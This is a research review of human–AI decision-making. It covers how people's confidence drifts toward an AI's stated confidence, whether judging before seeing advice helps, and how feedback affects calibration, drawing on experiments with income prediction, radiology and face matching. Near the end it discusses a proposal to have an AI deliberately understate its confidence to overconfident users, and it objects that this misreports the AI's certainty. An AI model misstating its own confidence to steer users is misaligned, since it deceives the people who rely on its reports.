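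Luck also makes the correlations noisy. When someone with a 64% chance of being right answers 40 yes-or-no questions, luck alone can give their score a standard deviation of up to 7.6 percentage points. Across all 120 profiles, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was only 5.3 points. Much of the variation in accuracy within a stage was therefore probably luck, which participants' average confidence could not be expected to track.

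If the drop in correlation was real, simple convergence can't explain it. The correlation stays the same if everyone's average confidence rises by the same amount or moves a fifth of the way toward 80.4%. People's confidence would have to have shifted by different amounts, in a way that had little to do with how accurate they were.

The income data could answer much of this question. Each participant rated 40 answers per stage, and Li and colleagues know which were right, so they could calculate everyone's AUROC2 before, during and after the work with the AI. The scores would be reasonably comparable because accuracy stayed flat. They could also test for copying by running their random forest on the profiles from stages 1 and 3. If participants had learned which profiles made the AI confident, their own confidence should follow the AI's more closely in stage 3 than in stage 1.

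### Calibration in the income experiment

Convergence can help or harm a person's calibration, depending on where their confidence starts. Li and colleagues grouped participants by whether their average confidence was above or below their own accuracy, and above or below the AI's 80.4%. Within each group, they correlated people's expected calibration error (ECE) with the gap between their confidence and the AI's, controlling for accuracy.

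| Participant's average confidence | People in stage 2 | People in stage 3 | Correlation of ECE with the gap, stage 2 | Correlation of ECE with the gap, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above their accuracy and above the AI's confidence | 25 | 29 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Above their accuracy but below the AI's confidence | 201 | 194 | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| Below their accuracy but above the AI's confidence | 0 | 0 | – | – |
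| Below their accuracy and below the AI's confidence | 44 | 47 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The correlation was negative among about three-quarters of the participants, meaning that people whose confidence was closer to the AI's were worse calibrated. These participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence took theirs further from their actual accuracy.

The correlations are striking, but they are partly a matter of arithmetic. Take someone whose average confidence c lies between their accuracy h and 80.4%. Their overconfidence is c − h and their gap to the AI is 80.4 − c, so

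overconfidence + gap = 80.4 − h

Among people with the same accuracy, the right-hand side is fixed, so anyone whose gap is one point smaller is one point more overconfident. If ECE were simply average overconfidence, the correlation after controlling for accuracy would be exactly −1 for this group and exactly +1 for the other two groups that had members. The actual correlations are less extreme because ECE is noisy with only 40 answers per person.

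The same correlations would therefore appear among people who had never seen an AI, if someone measured their distance from 80.4%. They only show which participants convergence would harm. Testing whether it harmed anyone would require comparing each person's ECE in stage 1 with their ECE in stage 2, but this analysis compares different people within the same stage.

By a rough estimate, the damage was modest. In stage 2, typical self-confidence was about 73% and accuracy was about 64%, a gap of nine points of overconfidence. Self-confidence shifted toward the AI's by a little over two points. Even if the AI's confidence caused all of that shift, most of the overconfidence existed before the AI was introduced.

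### Too many overrides or too few?

Upward convergence should make people less likely to follow AI advice, because people who feel surer of their own answers have more reason to insist on them. The more common concern is that people will follow AI advice too readily. To find out whether poor calibration went with poor decisions, Li and colleagues correlated participants' ECE in stage 2 with harmful overrides, where the person's wrong answer prevails over the AI's right one, and missed beneficial overrides, where the AI's wrong answer prevails over the person's right one. They call the first error under-reliance on the AI and the second over-reliance.

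| Correlation of ECE with | AI as advisor | AI as peer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful overrides | 0.34 (p = 0.001) | 0.57 (p < 0.001) |
| Missed beneficial overrides | −0.23 (p = 0.027) | 0.33 (p = 0.001) |
| Final accuracy | −0.22 (p = 0.042) | −0.43 (p < 0.001) |

Among the 90 people the AI advised, those with worse calibration stuck with more wrong answers and gave up fewer right ones, and their final accuracy was lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to inflated self-confidence, which made people rely more on themselves.

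Insisting more often was a poor strategy in this task. The AI was right on 80% of profiles, participants were right on about 64%, and the two agreed on about 69%. These figures imply that only the AI was right on roughly 23.5% of profiles and only the participant on roughly 7.4%. Someone who insists more often can gain accuracy on the profiles where only they are right, but loses it on those where only the AI is right, which are about three times as common.

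Participants seem to have overridden the AI too often. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11.9% of profiles, but their own judgment was right and the AI's wrong on only about 7.4%. Even if they had overridden the AI on all of that 7.4%, more than a third of their overrides would have been harmful. This calculation assumes that the advised participants were as accurate as the others, but only a large difference in accuracy would change the conclusion.

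However, harmful overrides alone don't show that convergence caused them, and the correlations with ECE are less informative than they look. The two weaker ones among advised participants would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three relationships. More importantly, differences in accuracy could produce all three correlations. Li and colleagues controlled for accuracy when they related ECE to the gap, but they describe these later figures as simple linear correlations. They also measured both kinds of error as percentages of tasks, so someone with more wrong first answers has more opportunities for harmful overrides.

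For example, suppose two participants are both 73% confident on average, and both keep their own answer in 40% of disagreements with an AI that is right 80% of the time. One participant is right 70% of the time and the other 58%, so they are overconfident by 3 and 15 points. If their errors are independent of the AI's, the less accurate participant makes harmful overrides on 13.4% of profiles, compared with 9.6% for the other. The less accurate participant also misses fewer beneficial overrides (7.0% against 8.4%), because they have fewer right answers to abandon, and has lower final accuracy (71% against 76%). All three differences have the same signs as the reported correlations, even though the two participants are equally confident and equally likely to keep their own answer when they disagree with the AI.

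The peer results are harder to explain this way. When the software adopted the more confident answer, people with a higher ECE had more errors of both kinds. Inflated ratings would explain the harmful overrides but should have reduced the missed beneficial ones. Some participants must also have given low ratings to right answers, either because they were underconfident or because their ratings separated right and wrong answers poorly. The correlations may be stronger in this arrangement because the software always followed the ratings, while a person receiving advice can still reconsider.

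Other evidence also suggests that confident people use AI advice less. Before the event-planning experiment that found no carry-over, Colombatto and colleagues ran another in which 200 people could choose whether to get GPT-4's advice on each event. Those who were more confident in their own planning asked for advice less often, and when they did ask, their plans resembled the advice less. This is also a correlation, and confident people may have been better planners, but it fits the idea that raising self-confidence leads to more overrides.

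An overconfident AI could change this balance. In the income experiment, the AI's average confidence was almost equal to its accuracy, so any increase in self-confidence tilted the comparison toward the person. Suppose instead that an AI is right 70% of the time but says it is 90% sure, and that the radiologist moves a fifth of the way toward it. A rating of 75% on a clear scan becomes 78%, still well below the AI's 90%. A radiologist who took the AI's figure at face value would defer and miss an override worth making. Convergence adds 3 points to the radiologist's confidence, but the AI's figure is inflated by 20, so an overconfident AI would tend to cause too few overrides despite making the person surer of themselves.

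### When convergence improves calibration

A person's average confidence gets closer to their accuracy when the AI's confidence pulls it in the right direction and not too far. In the income experiment, the 25 people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI in stage 2 would have benefited from moving down. The 44 people who were underconfident and less confident than the AI would have benefited from moving up, but only to a point. Someone who is right 72% of the time and feels 66% sure becomes better calibrated as their confidence rises to 72%, but if it reaches 78%, they are as overconfident as they were underconfident at the start.

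Convergence should also help when the person and a well-calibrated AI are about equally accurate, because the AI's average confidence is then a good target for both. Li and colleagues make this point by analogy with human pairs, where Bang found that equally able partners benefit from using the confidence scale in the same way. Even then, convergence improves only the person's average confidence, not how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

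Li and colleagues suggest using convergence deliberately, by giving overconfident people an AI that expresses less confidence. But the override rule compares the person's confidence with the AI's stated confidence, and this approach lowers both. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time but says it is 60% confident. A person who is right 64% of the time and feels 73% sure moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's figure, to about 70%, so their overconfidence falls from nine points to six. Their confidence is still above the AI's stated 60%, however, so they now override an AI that is much more accurate than they are. If they felt equally sure about every case and overrode the AI every time, final accuracy would be 64% instead of 80%. An AI that understates its confidence might still be useful in training sessions where nobody acts on its advice.

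### How does AI assistance affect self-assessment?

Several other studies examined how well people judge themselves when an AI helps them. These studies varied the help people got rather than the confidence the AI stated, so their results can't be evidence of convergence. They still matter here because assistance could damage the self-assessment people need to override the AI well, even if their confidence didn't move toward the AI's.

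Colombatto and colleagues' two studies gave different results. They scored each plan by how many steps it shared with a model answer, and checked whether people who had been more confident beforehand wrote more complete plans. In the first study, people chose whether to get advice. Among those who asked for it, each standard deviation of extra self-confidence went with a plan about two percentage points less complete. Among those who declined, it went with a plan about two points more complete, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two estimates was just significant (p = 0.046).

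The second study, which tested carry-over, randomly assigned people to receive advice or not. More confident people wrote more complete plans (p = 0.030), and advice had no significant effect on this relationship (p = 0.154). Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the disruption in the first study came from people's decisions to rely on the AI, not from seeing its advice.

The scoring may explain part of the first result. The AI's advice was very detailed, and people who asked for it produced plans that covered 55% of the model answer, compared with 27% for those who declined. Confident people borrowed less from the advice, so their plans would have been less complete even if they had judged their own ability perfectly. The second study is better evidence of what advice itself does because it used random assignment. Neither study measured calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches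 the rate of being right, because a confidence rating from 1 to 7 doesn't correspond to a specific accuracy.

One part of these studies bears more closely on overrides, because Colombatto and colleagues had secretly deleted important steps from the AI's advice. In the second study, people who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. Seeing an incomplete plan apparently made people less likely to think of what it lacked. More confident people included more of the missing steps, and this was equally true with and without advice, so self-confidence kept some value as a sign of who could improve on the AI.

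Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that assistance impaired calibration. Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked unaided. Those who handed over part of the judgment became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident.

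The underconfidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that more AI involvement always makes people more confident. It probably arose because help with both parts raised accuracy more than confidence, as the first half of the title suggests. If so, people may have judged their own ability no worse than before but underestimated how much the help improved their accuracy. Overconfidence and underconfidence would also need different remedies, since overconfident people override too often and underconfident people defer too often.

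The most widely publicized evidence concerns people's estimates of their own scores. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overestimate to AI use.

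The second study doesn't support that headline. Fernandes and colleagues paid people for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
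| AUROC2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second study, people overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without the AI. The first study had suggested that AI roughly doubled this bias, but its comparison group came from an earlier experiment by other researchers. The second study is more convincing because it recruited both groups for the same experiment under the same payment scheme.

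AI also had little visible effect on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as the two AUROC2 values are nearly identical. However, ChatGPT's help made the problems effectively easier, which tends to raise AUROC2, so sensitivity could have fallen slightly even though the values are similar. An AUROC2 of 0.62, the same as the invented radiologist's, is also low. It means a person can't tell many of their good answers from their bad ones, with or without AI.

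ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 on these problems, slightly but significantly more than the people who used it in either study. They would have done a little better by copying its answers, so overriding the AI did more harm than good on average, as in the income experiment.

These scores and ratings describe what people achieved with ChatGPT, but the decision to override it depends on how well they think they would do alone. In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants before they started how many of the 20 problems they would solve on their own, and the average guess was 11.64. After participants had worked through all 20 with ChatGPT, the average was 11.61, while their estimate of what the AI could solve alone had risen from 16.5 to 17.7. They were probably still overestimating themselves, since unaided people in the second study solved only 9.7, but using ChatGPT had not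 raised their estimate of their own ability.

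## Does it help to judge before seeing the AI's advice?

A common safeguard against following an AI too readily is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In this person-first order, a radiologist examines the scan, records a diagnosis and a confidence level, sees the software's output, and then keeps or changes both. In the AI-first order, the radiologist reads the software's output, such as "no lesion, 70%", before opening the scan and giving a diagnosis. In a third arrangement, the scan and the output appear together, and the radiologist gives a single diagnosis. Some person-first systems show the AI's answer only on request, or only when it contradicts the person's.

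Only the person-first order produces a judgment made without the AI's advice. In the other two, the radiologist may never independently estimate their own chance of being right, which they need to compare with the AI's under the override rule. Nobody can later check who tended to be right when the two differed, because nobody recorded what the radiologist would have said alone.

### Two routes of influence

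An AI's answer to a case can affect a person's confidence on that case. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a number or answer that people see early becomes a starting point and they don't move far enough away from it. In the Olympics experiment, where people saw a suggested probability before estimating a team's chances, Wunderlich and colleagues found that estimates shifted toward the suggestion in every sport, age group and level of expertise.

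The other way an AI can shift someone's confidence is through earlier cases. Suppose a radiologist would rate a certain scan at 70% if they had never used the software. Months of seeing outputs near 90% have raised their usual confidence by three points, and seeing "lesion, 90%" on this scan would add another ten. They report 83% if they see the output first and 73% if they judge first. Judging first prevents the ten-point increase but not the three-point one, so the 73% looks like an independent opinion even though earlier outputs influenced it.

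In the income experiment by Li and colleagues, judging first didn't stop participants' confidence from moving closer to the AI's. The shift appeared even in their confidence in their first judgments, which they always made before seeing the AI's answer. Anchoring on the AI's answer to the same profile therefore can't explain it.

Judging first could conceivably strengthen carry-over, because it lets people compare their own number directly with the AI's on every case, such as their 70% with its 80%. The income experiment can't test this because it never varied the order.

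### First and final confidence

People's confidence moved much closer to the AI's once they had seen its answer. Among the 90 participants the AI advised, the average gap between their confidence and the AI's was 7.94 points for first judgments and 2.98 for final ones. The gap was also smaller on profiles where the person's final answer matched the AI's (3.28 points) than on those where it didn't (6.82).

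Li and colleagues suggest that people who accept the AI's answer also adopt some of its confidence. That may be right, but part of the difference between 3.28 and 6.82 is probably noise. People rejected the AI's answer on only about 12% of profiles, or about five per person. An average of five ratings varies more than an average of 35, so it tends to be further from any target.

Moving toward the AI at this point can be perfectly rational. The participants' accuracy and their rate of agreement with the AI imply that when the two agreed at first, they were both right about 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI was right about 76% of the time. Someone who knew these figures and always gave the AI's answer in the end should have been 82% sure after agreements and 76% sure after disagreements. About 69% of profiles were agreements, so their average final confidence should have been

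0.69 × 82% + 0.31 × 76% ≈ 80%

This is almost exactly the AI's average confidence, and the person would have reached it without imitating anyone. Anyone who adopts a well-calibrated AI's answers will be right as often as the AI, so they should be about as confident. Real participants sometimes kept their own answers, which could have changed the appropriate level of confidence by a few points. If the AI overstated its certainty, the same shift would leave people more confident than their accuracy justified.

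The small final gap is therefore not evidence of damage. The shift in ratings of first judgments is more worrying, because those ratings should reflect what the person can do alone.

### Experiments that changed the order

Few experiments have varied whether people judge before seeing the AI's advice and recorded confidence in a way that allows a comparison. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The software gave a likelihood for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red flag. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience, but they don't describe the assignment as random.

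Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it slightly more often than those who judged first (91% of findings against 89%). The difference was clearer near the 60% threshold, where a tiny change in the AI's estimated likelihood determined whether a flag appeared.

| AI's likelihood for the finding | Reported by radiologists who saw the AI at once | Reported by radiologists who judged first |
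|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

Both groups reported more findings above the threshold, but the jump was 28 points for radiologists who saw the AI's flags first and 15 points for those who judged first. The group that judged first revised too few answers for the flags to explain much of its jump, which probably reflects differences between the X-rays. The other group's extra 13 points look like anchoring, which was concentrated in less urgent findings and almost absent for critical ones.

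Judging first made no visible difference to how closely the radiologists' ratings followed the AI's. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, their likelihood ratings differed by 15 points on average if the radiologist saw the AI's output immediately, and by 16 points if the radiologist judged first. These ratings are an imperfect measure of self-confidence because they concern whether a finding is present, and because about three-quarters of all ratings stayed at the default of 0%.

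Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output may have felt less doubt when they disagreed with it. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time if they had seen the output at once, compared with 6% if they had judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreement should lower a person's confidence even when overriding the AI is correct, so the radiologists who judged first may have doubted themselves too little. But with so few participants, both differences could easily be due to chance.

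Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran a larger experiment that people often cite in favor of judging first. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in these three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately.

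That comparison pools the three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so we can't attribute the benefit to judging first. Making people wait may have worked just as well. People given the slower designs also did no better over all the meals, and when the AI was wrong they found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people without an AI. The researchers did not record how confident participants were in their own answers.

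People who copy an AI less are not necessarily less affected by its confidence, as shown in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly assigned student teachers to judge classroom situations before or after reading an AI's recommendation, and recorded their confidence in both orders. For each of 12 situations, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as right only if both matched an expert panel's choice. Half the recommendations were good and half were misleading.

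| With misleading recommendations | Judged first (72 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Confidence when right | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Confidence when wrong | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 69% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice cut full copying by 21 percentage points and raised accuracy by 16, but average confidence differed by only about one point. Both groups were overconfident, by 17 points if they judged first and 32 points if they didn't. The group that judged first was better calibrated because it got more answers right, not because it was less confident. Confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones by about the same amount in both groups, 13 points in one and 12 in the other.

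The recommendations were written advice with no confidence figures, so the experiment says little about whether the order affects convergence. It also exaggerates how much judging first would help with a better AI. With good recommendations, people who judged first were right 65.2% of the time and the others 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. If both results held for an AI that misleads people on one case in five, judging first would raise accuracy by

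0.2 × 16.2 − 0.8 × 1.0 ≈ 2.4 points

With an AI that was wrong on one case in twenty, the advantage would vanish.

Face matching with a highly accurate AI fits this expectation. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from software that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of their three experiments, 86 people did the task without AI, with the AI's answer shown alongside the photographs, and by judging first and seeing the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They did better with the AI than without it, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions with advice.

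Showing advice only after a disagreement leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants' first answers contained the same mistake, so they got no message and no chance to revise. When the AI's wrong answer contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 84% of the time.

Kokje and colleagues asked for confidence ratings only when people judged before seeing the AI's advice, and only after a disagreement, so the ratings can't show whether judging first affects confidence. People felt surer when they rejected wrong advice than when they ended up wrong. But when they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, they felt no surer than when they ended up wrong.

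### What judging first costs

The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per X-ray whether they saw the AI's output immediately or after making their own diagnosis, even though diagnosing first adds a step. The averages are so imprecise that the true difference could be more than a minute, so this is weak evidence that diagnosing first takes no extra time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who saw the output immediately may have considered it more carefully, while those who had already made a diagnosis often only glanced at it.

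The radiologists who judged first also seemed to value the software less, calling it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group (p = 0.11). In the meal experiment, people found the slower designs more complex than immediate advice. If people dislike a safeguard, it may fail in a busy clinic, where a radiologist could enter any first answer just to see the AI's.

A more serious drawback is that people may stick with their first answer. The radiologists changed their diagnosis in only 5% of disagreements with the software, although it matched the experts' majority view more often than they did. By contrast, the face matchers switched in 44% of disagreements, and the advised participants in the income experiment switched in roughly 62%. The radiologists' expertise may explain part of the difference, as may the effort of reopening a list of 33 findings.

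People who feel surer of their first answer are less willing to give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels and 36% at the highest. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so it didn't arise simply because confident people had better answers.

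The two routes can work against each other here. If earlier cases have inflated someone's confidence, judging first gets them to commit to an answer while they are too sure of it. They then copy fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they may also dismiss corrections they needed and so keep more of their own mistakes.

People can evidently commit to an answer and still learn from advice, at least when the advice comes with reasons they can check. Among Yan's participants who judged first, good recommendations turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19.5% of cases, and misleading ones did the reverse in 10.3%.

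### What people did the day before

Carry-over may depend more on the order of whole sessions than on the order within a case. Participants in the second-look experiments by Friedemann and colleagues believed their simulated partners were human. Half began with the version that had feedback and a joint decision, half began with the version that had neither, and everyone switched versions on a later day.

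In the first experiment, people did the same dot task on both days. The main evidence that their private confidence changed was the partner's differing effect on requests for a second look. This evidence was stronger among people who started without feedback than among those who had already done the task with it. The researchers explain that feedback gave people a stable view of how good they were, so by the second day they could learn little about the task from a partner's confidence.

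In the second experiment, where the task changed from one day to the next, session order made no detectable difference (p = 0.67), as the explanation predicts. If people had merely learned to be wary of partners, the first day should have protected them on the second even though the task had changed.

But the evidence is thin. Only about 15 people did each order in the first experiment, and the reported F value of 5.1 gives a p-value of about 0.03, not the p < 0.01 in the article. A rough comparison gives p = 0.11 for the difference between the two experiments, if both effects ran in the same direction. The session with feedback also included joint decisions, which could have changed how people treated their partners. And the order effect appeared in requests for a second look, so it doesn't show that people's reported confidence became less responsive to the partner.

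Still, the idea would explain why judging first protects a radiologist's diagnosis on the present scan but not always their stated confidence. Even with the AI's answer hidden, the radiologist needs some basis for deciding whether a feeling of moderate certainty deserves 70% or 80%. Radiologists who know they are right on about 70% of such scans can use that figure, but those who don't know their own accuracy may borrow the software's figure, even when its output for this scan is hidden.

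Researchers could compare the two kinds of protection directly by giving all participants practice before introducing an AI, but giving only half of them feedback. Within each group, some people would judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, and others would see the answer alongside the case. Every few cases, the AI would give no answer, so that the researchers could measure unaided confidence in both orders. If a settled view of one's own accuracy matters more than judging first, practice with feedback should keep confidence steady on the cases without an AI answer, and the order should make little difference.

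The switch from dots to colors suggests that this protection has a limit. A radiologist who has spent years learning whether their readings of knee scans were right might not let a very confident AI change how confident they are, but their confidence might still move toward the AI's when they start reading shoulder scans.

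## What else keeps a person's confidence tied to their own accuracy?

Radiologists who know how often they are right on a given kind of scan have little reason to adopt the AI's confidence. Feedback and training can give them that knowledge. Designers can also change the confidence the AI displays, or have a program correct people's confidence ratings afterwards. Researchers have tested how feedback affects convergence, but not how the other measures do.

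| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Feedback on every answer | Weakened convergence in the income experiment |
| Thinking prompts and bets | Tested for calibration, not against convergence |
| Telling people they are overconfident | Tested for calibration, not against convergence |
| Withholding the AI's confidence | Tested for its effect on final confidence |
| Correcting the AI's confidence | Tested for its effect on decisions |
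| Fitting the AI's confidence to the user's | Tested for its effect on decisions |
| A less confident AI for overconfident people | Only proposed |
| Recalibrating people's ratings | Only proposed for this purpose |

### Feedback on one's own answers

Feedback gives people evidence about their accuracy that competes with the AI's figure. Suppose a participant in the income task has no idea how good they are, so they take the AI's 80% as a guess about themselves and give it as much weight as 20 of their own answers. Once they learn that k of their n answers were right, a sensible estimate of their accuracy is

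(0.80 × 20 + k) / (20 + n)

If feedback shows that a person got 26 of 40 answers right, their estimate drops to 70%, and with 130 of 200 right it drops to 66%. Without feedback, it stays at 80% however many profiles they judge. The weight of 20 is invented, but any weight gives the same pattern. That pattern fits the weaker convergence among participants who got feedback.

To keep a person's confidence tied to their accuracy, feedback has to be about their own answer. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which people became less confident in themselves when the AI got worse. Bad advice led to more joint mistakes, and people took the negative feedback as a judgment of themselves. The income experiment avoided this problem by telling participants separately whether they and the AI had been right.

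Outside experiments, feedback often comes late or not at all. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* gives the example of a radiologist reading mammograms, who can get a definite answer only through surgery. Sometimes a person sees the outcome only if they choose one of the two options. As Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) point out in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

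One-sided feedback can mislead people about their accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a lesion, and a radiologist reports a lesion in 14 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 healthy patients. Surgeons operate only on the 22 patients with a reported lesion. The radiologist then hears about 14 right answers and 8 wrong ones, or 64% right, although 86% of the 100 readings were right. The radiologist may never learn about the six missed lesions.

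People's confidence follows feedback even when the feedback is skewed. In two experiments, *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* compared blocks of mostly positive feedback with blocks of mostly negative feedback. People's estimates of their own performance differed greatly (Cohen's d = 1.77 in both experiments), although their actual performance did not change.

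*Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* found in three experiments that, without feedback, people judge their overall performance partly by how sure they felt along the way. An AI that makes people surer of each answer might therefore also raise their opinion of their ability, with no feedback to correct it. Nobody seems to have tested this. A hospital could provide some of that feedback by mixing archived scans with known outcomes into the scans its staff read.

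### Training people to rate themselves

Ma and colleagues (CHI 2024) earlier tested ways to calibrate people's self-confidence. Cau and Spano, who build on that study in *Beyond Awareness* (2025), report that it compared prompts to think, bets, and real-time feedback. These methods improved people's calibration, and feedback also improved the joint performance of people and AI. But better calibration wasn't enough to make people rely on the AI appropriately.

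The feedback labeled confident wrong answers "overconfident", unsure right answers "underconfident", and all other answers a match. These labels are a poor guide to calibration because people can get the most matches by reporting high confidence on every answer. Someone with a 64% chance of being right gets a match 64% of the time by reporting high confidence and only 36% of the time by reporting low confidence.

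Cau and Spano used the same labels with the income task. In their first study, 128 people judged 20 profiles each. Of these people, 116 were overconfident by more than five percentage points, and one was underconfident by that much. In the second study, 159 people judged 20 profiles with feedback, then saw a report on their calibration with an overall label and a chart of their accuracy at different confidence levels. They then judged 20 more profiles in one of three conditions, with 53 people in each.

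| | No AI | AI's answer after a first judgment | Personalized AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first 20 profiles | 62.3% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy, next 20 profiles | 60.4% | 70.3% | 67.1% |
| ECE, first 20 profiles | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| ECE, next 20 profiles | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Overconfident people, first 20 profiles | 42 | 49 | 49 |
| Overconfident people, next 20 profiles | 44 | 25 | 34 |

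The group without AI tested whether telling people about their overconfidence helps, and it did not improve at all. Cau and Spano conclude that this kind of feedback is not enough by itself. However, everyone got feedback from the first profile on, so the study did not measure how overconfident people were beforehand, and some of the benefit could have come within the first few profiles.

The labels in the report were also unreliable. With 20 answers, a person's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so even someone whose average confidence exactly matched a true accuracy of 62% would fall within the five-point band for "well-calibrated" only about a third of the time.

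The large drop in ECE among people with AI advice is not a sign of better self-assessment. In the group that judged first, ECE fell from 0.16 before people saw the advice to 0.09 afterwards. The researchers had picked profiles on which the AI's accuracy matched its confidence, so anyone who copied its answers and percentages would get a low ECE almost automatically. Cau and Spano also attribute the improvement to excessive agreement with the AI. When the AI was wrong, 86% of the final answers from overconfident people in the group that judged first were wrong too.

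The personalized AI used each person's record to decide when to show advice. In practice, 46 of the 53 people got the same treatment. They saw the AI's answer immediately when its confidence was high, and after making their own judgment when it was low. This did not significantly improve accuracy or calibration compared with always judging first.

Cau and Spano also tested two personality traits, and neither had a significant effect on calibration in their main analyses. People who enjoy effortful thinking (need for cognition) rated their own accuracy higher without being more accurate. People more willing to weigh evidence against their own views (actively open-minded thinking) were more accurate on the second set of profiles (p = 0.047) and agreed with the AI more often. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was not reliably lower, though (p = 0.19). Cau and Spano describe a study by Martin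 and Mandel in which more open-minded people were better calibrated, and neither of two kinds of feedback reduced overconfidence.

### Changing the confidence the AI shows

Hiding the AI's confidence is the simplest change and leaves people no number to match, but they assume that machines are confident even when no confidence is stated. They also need some idea of how likely the AI is to be right to judge when to override it. Hiding uncertainty may not make people less sure of themselves, either. In the medical experiment from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, self-confidence was highest in the group that saw no uncertainty, and participants in every group were more confident in their own answers than in the AI's.

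Correcting an AI's inflated confidence only partly reduces a person's overconfidence. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time, feels 73% sure, and moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's confidence. If the AI is right 80% of the time but its stated confidence is 95%, the person ends up at 77%. If its stated confidence is lowered to 80%, matching its accuracy, the person ends up at 74%, which is still ten points too high. The AI in the income experiment was already well calibrated, so correcting its confidence would have changed almost nothing.

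Better-calibrated AI confidence scores don't reliably improve people's decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the AI's confidence was skewed. They also cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. Neither result is about human confidence converging toward the AI's.

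Li and colleagues propose going further by giving overconfident people an AI that expresses less confidence. One objection is that this misreports how certain the AI is, so people would override it too often. Users who discover the adjustment may also stop trusting the confidence the AI reports. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) assumes that trust depends on how well calibrated an AI seems.

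People can learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence even when it is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants got feedback after each of 50 trials. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, their accuracy rose from 62% to 88% with an underconfident AI and from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one.

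Li and Steyvers modeled how people translate the AI's stated confidence c into a belief v about its accuracy:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. When the AI states 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so only b matters. With the underconfident AI, b rose from 0.57 to 2.5 on average, so people went from reading "50%" as about 64% to reading it as about 92%.

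This makes the proposal hard to get right. With good feedback, people would learn to correct for the understatement and override sensibly, but they would also learn about their own accuracy and so need the intervention less. Without feedback, they would probably take the figure at face value. People who recognize the understatement might still imitate the figure when they rate themselves, but this experiment did not measure self-confidence.

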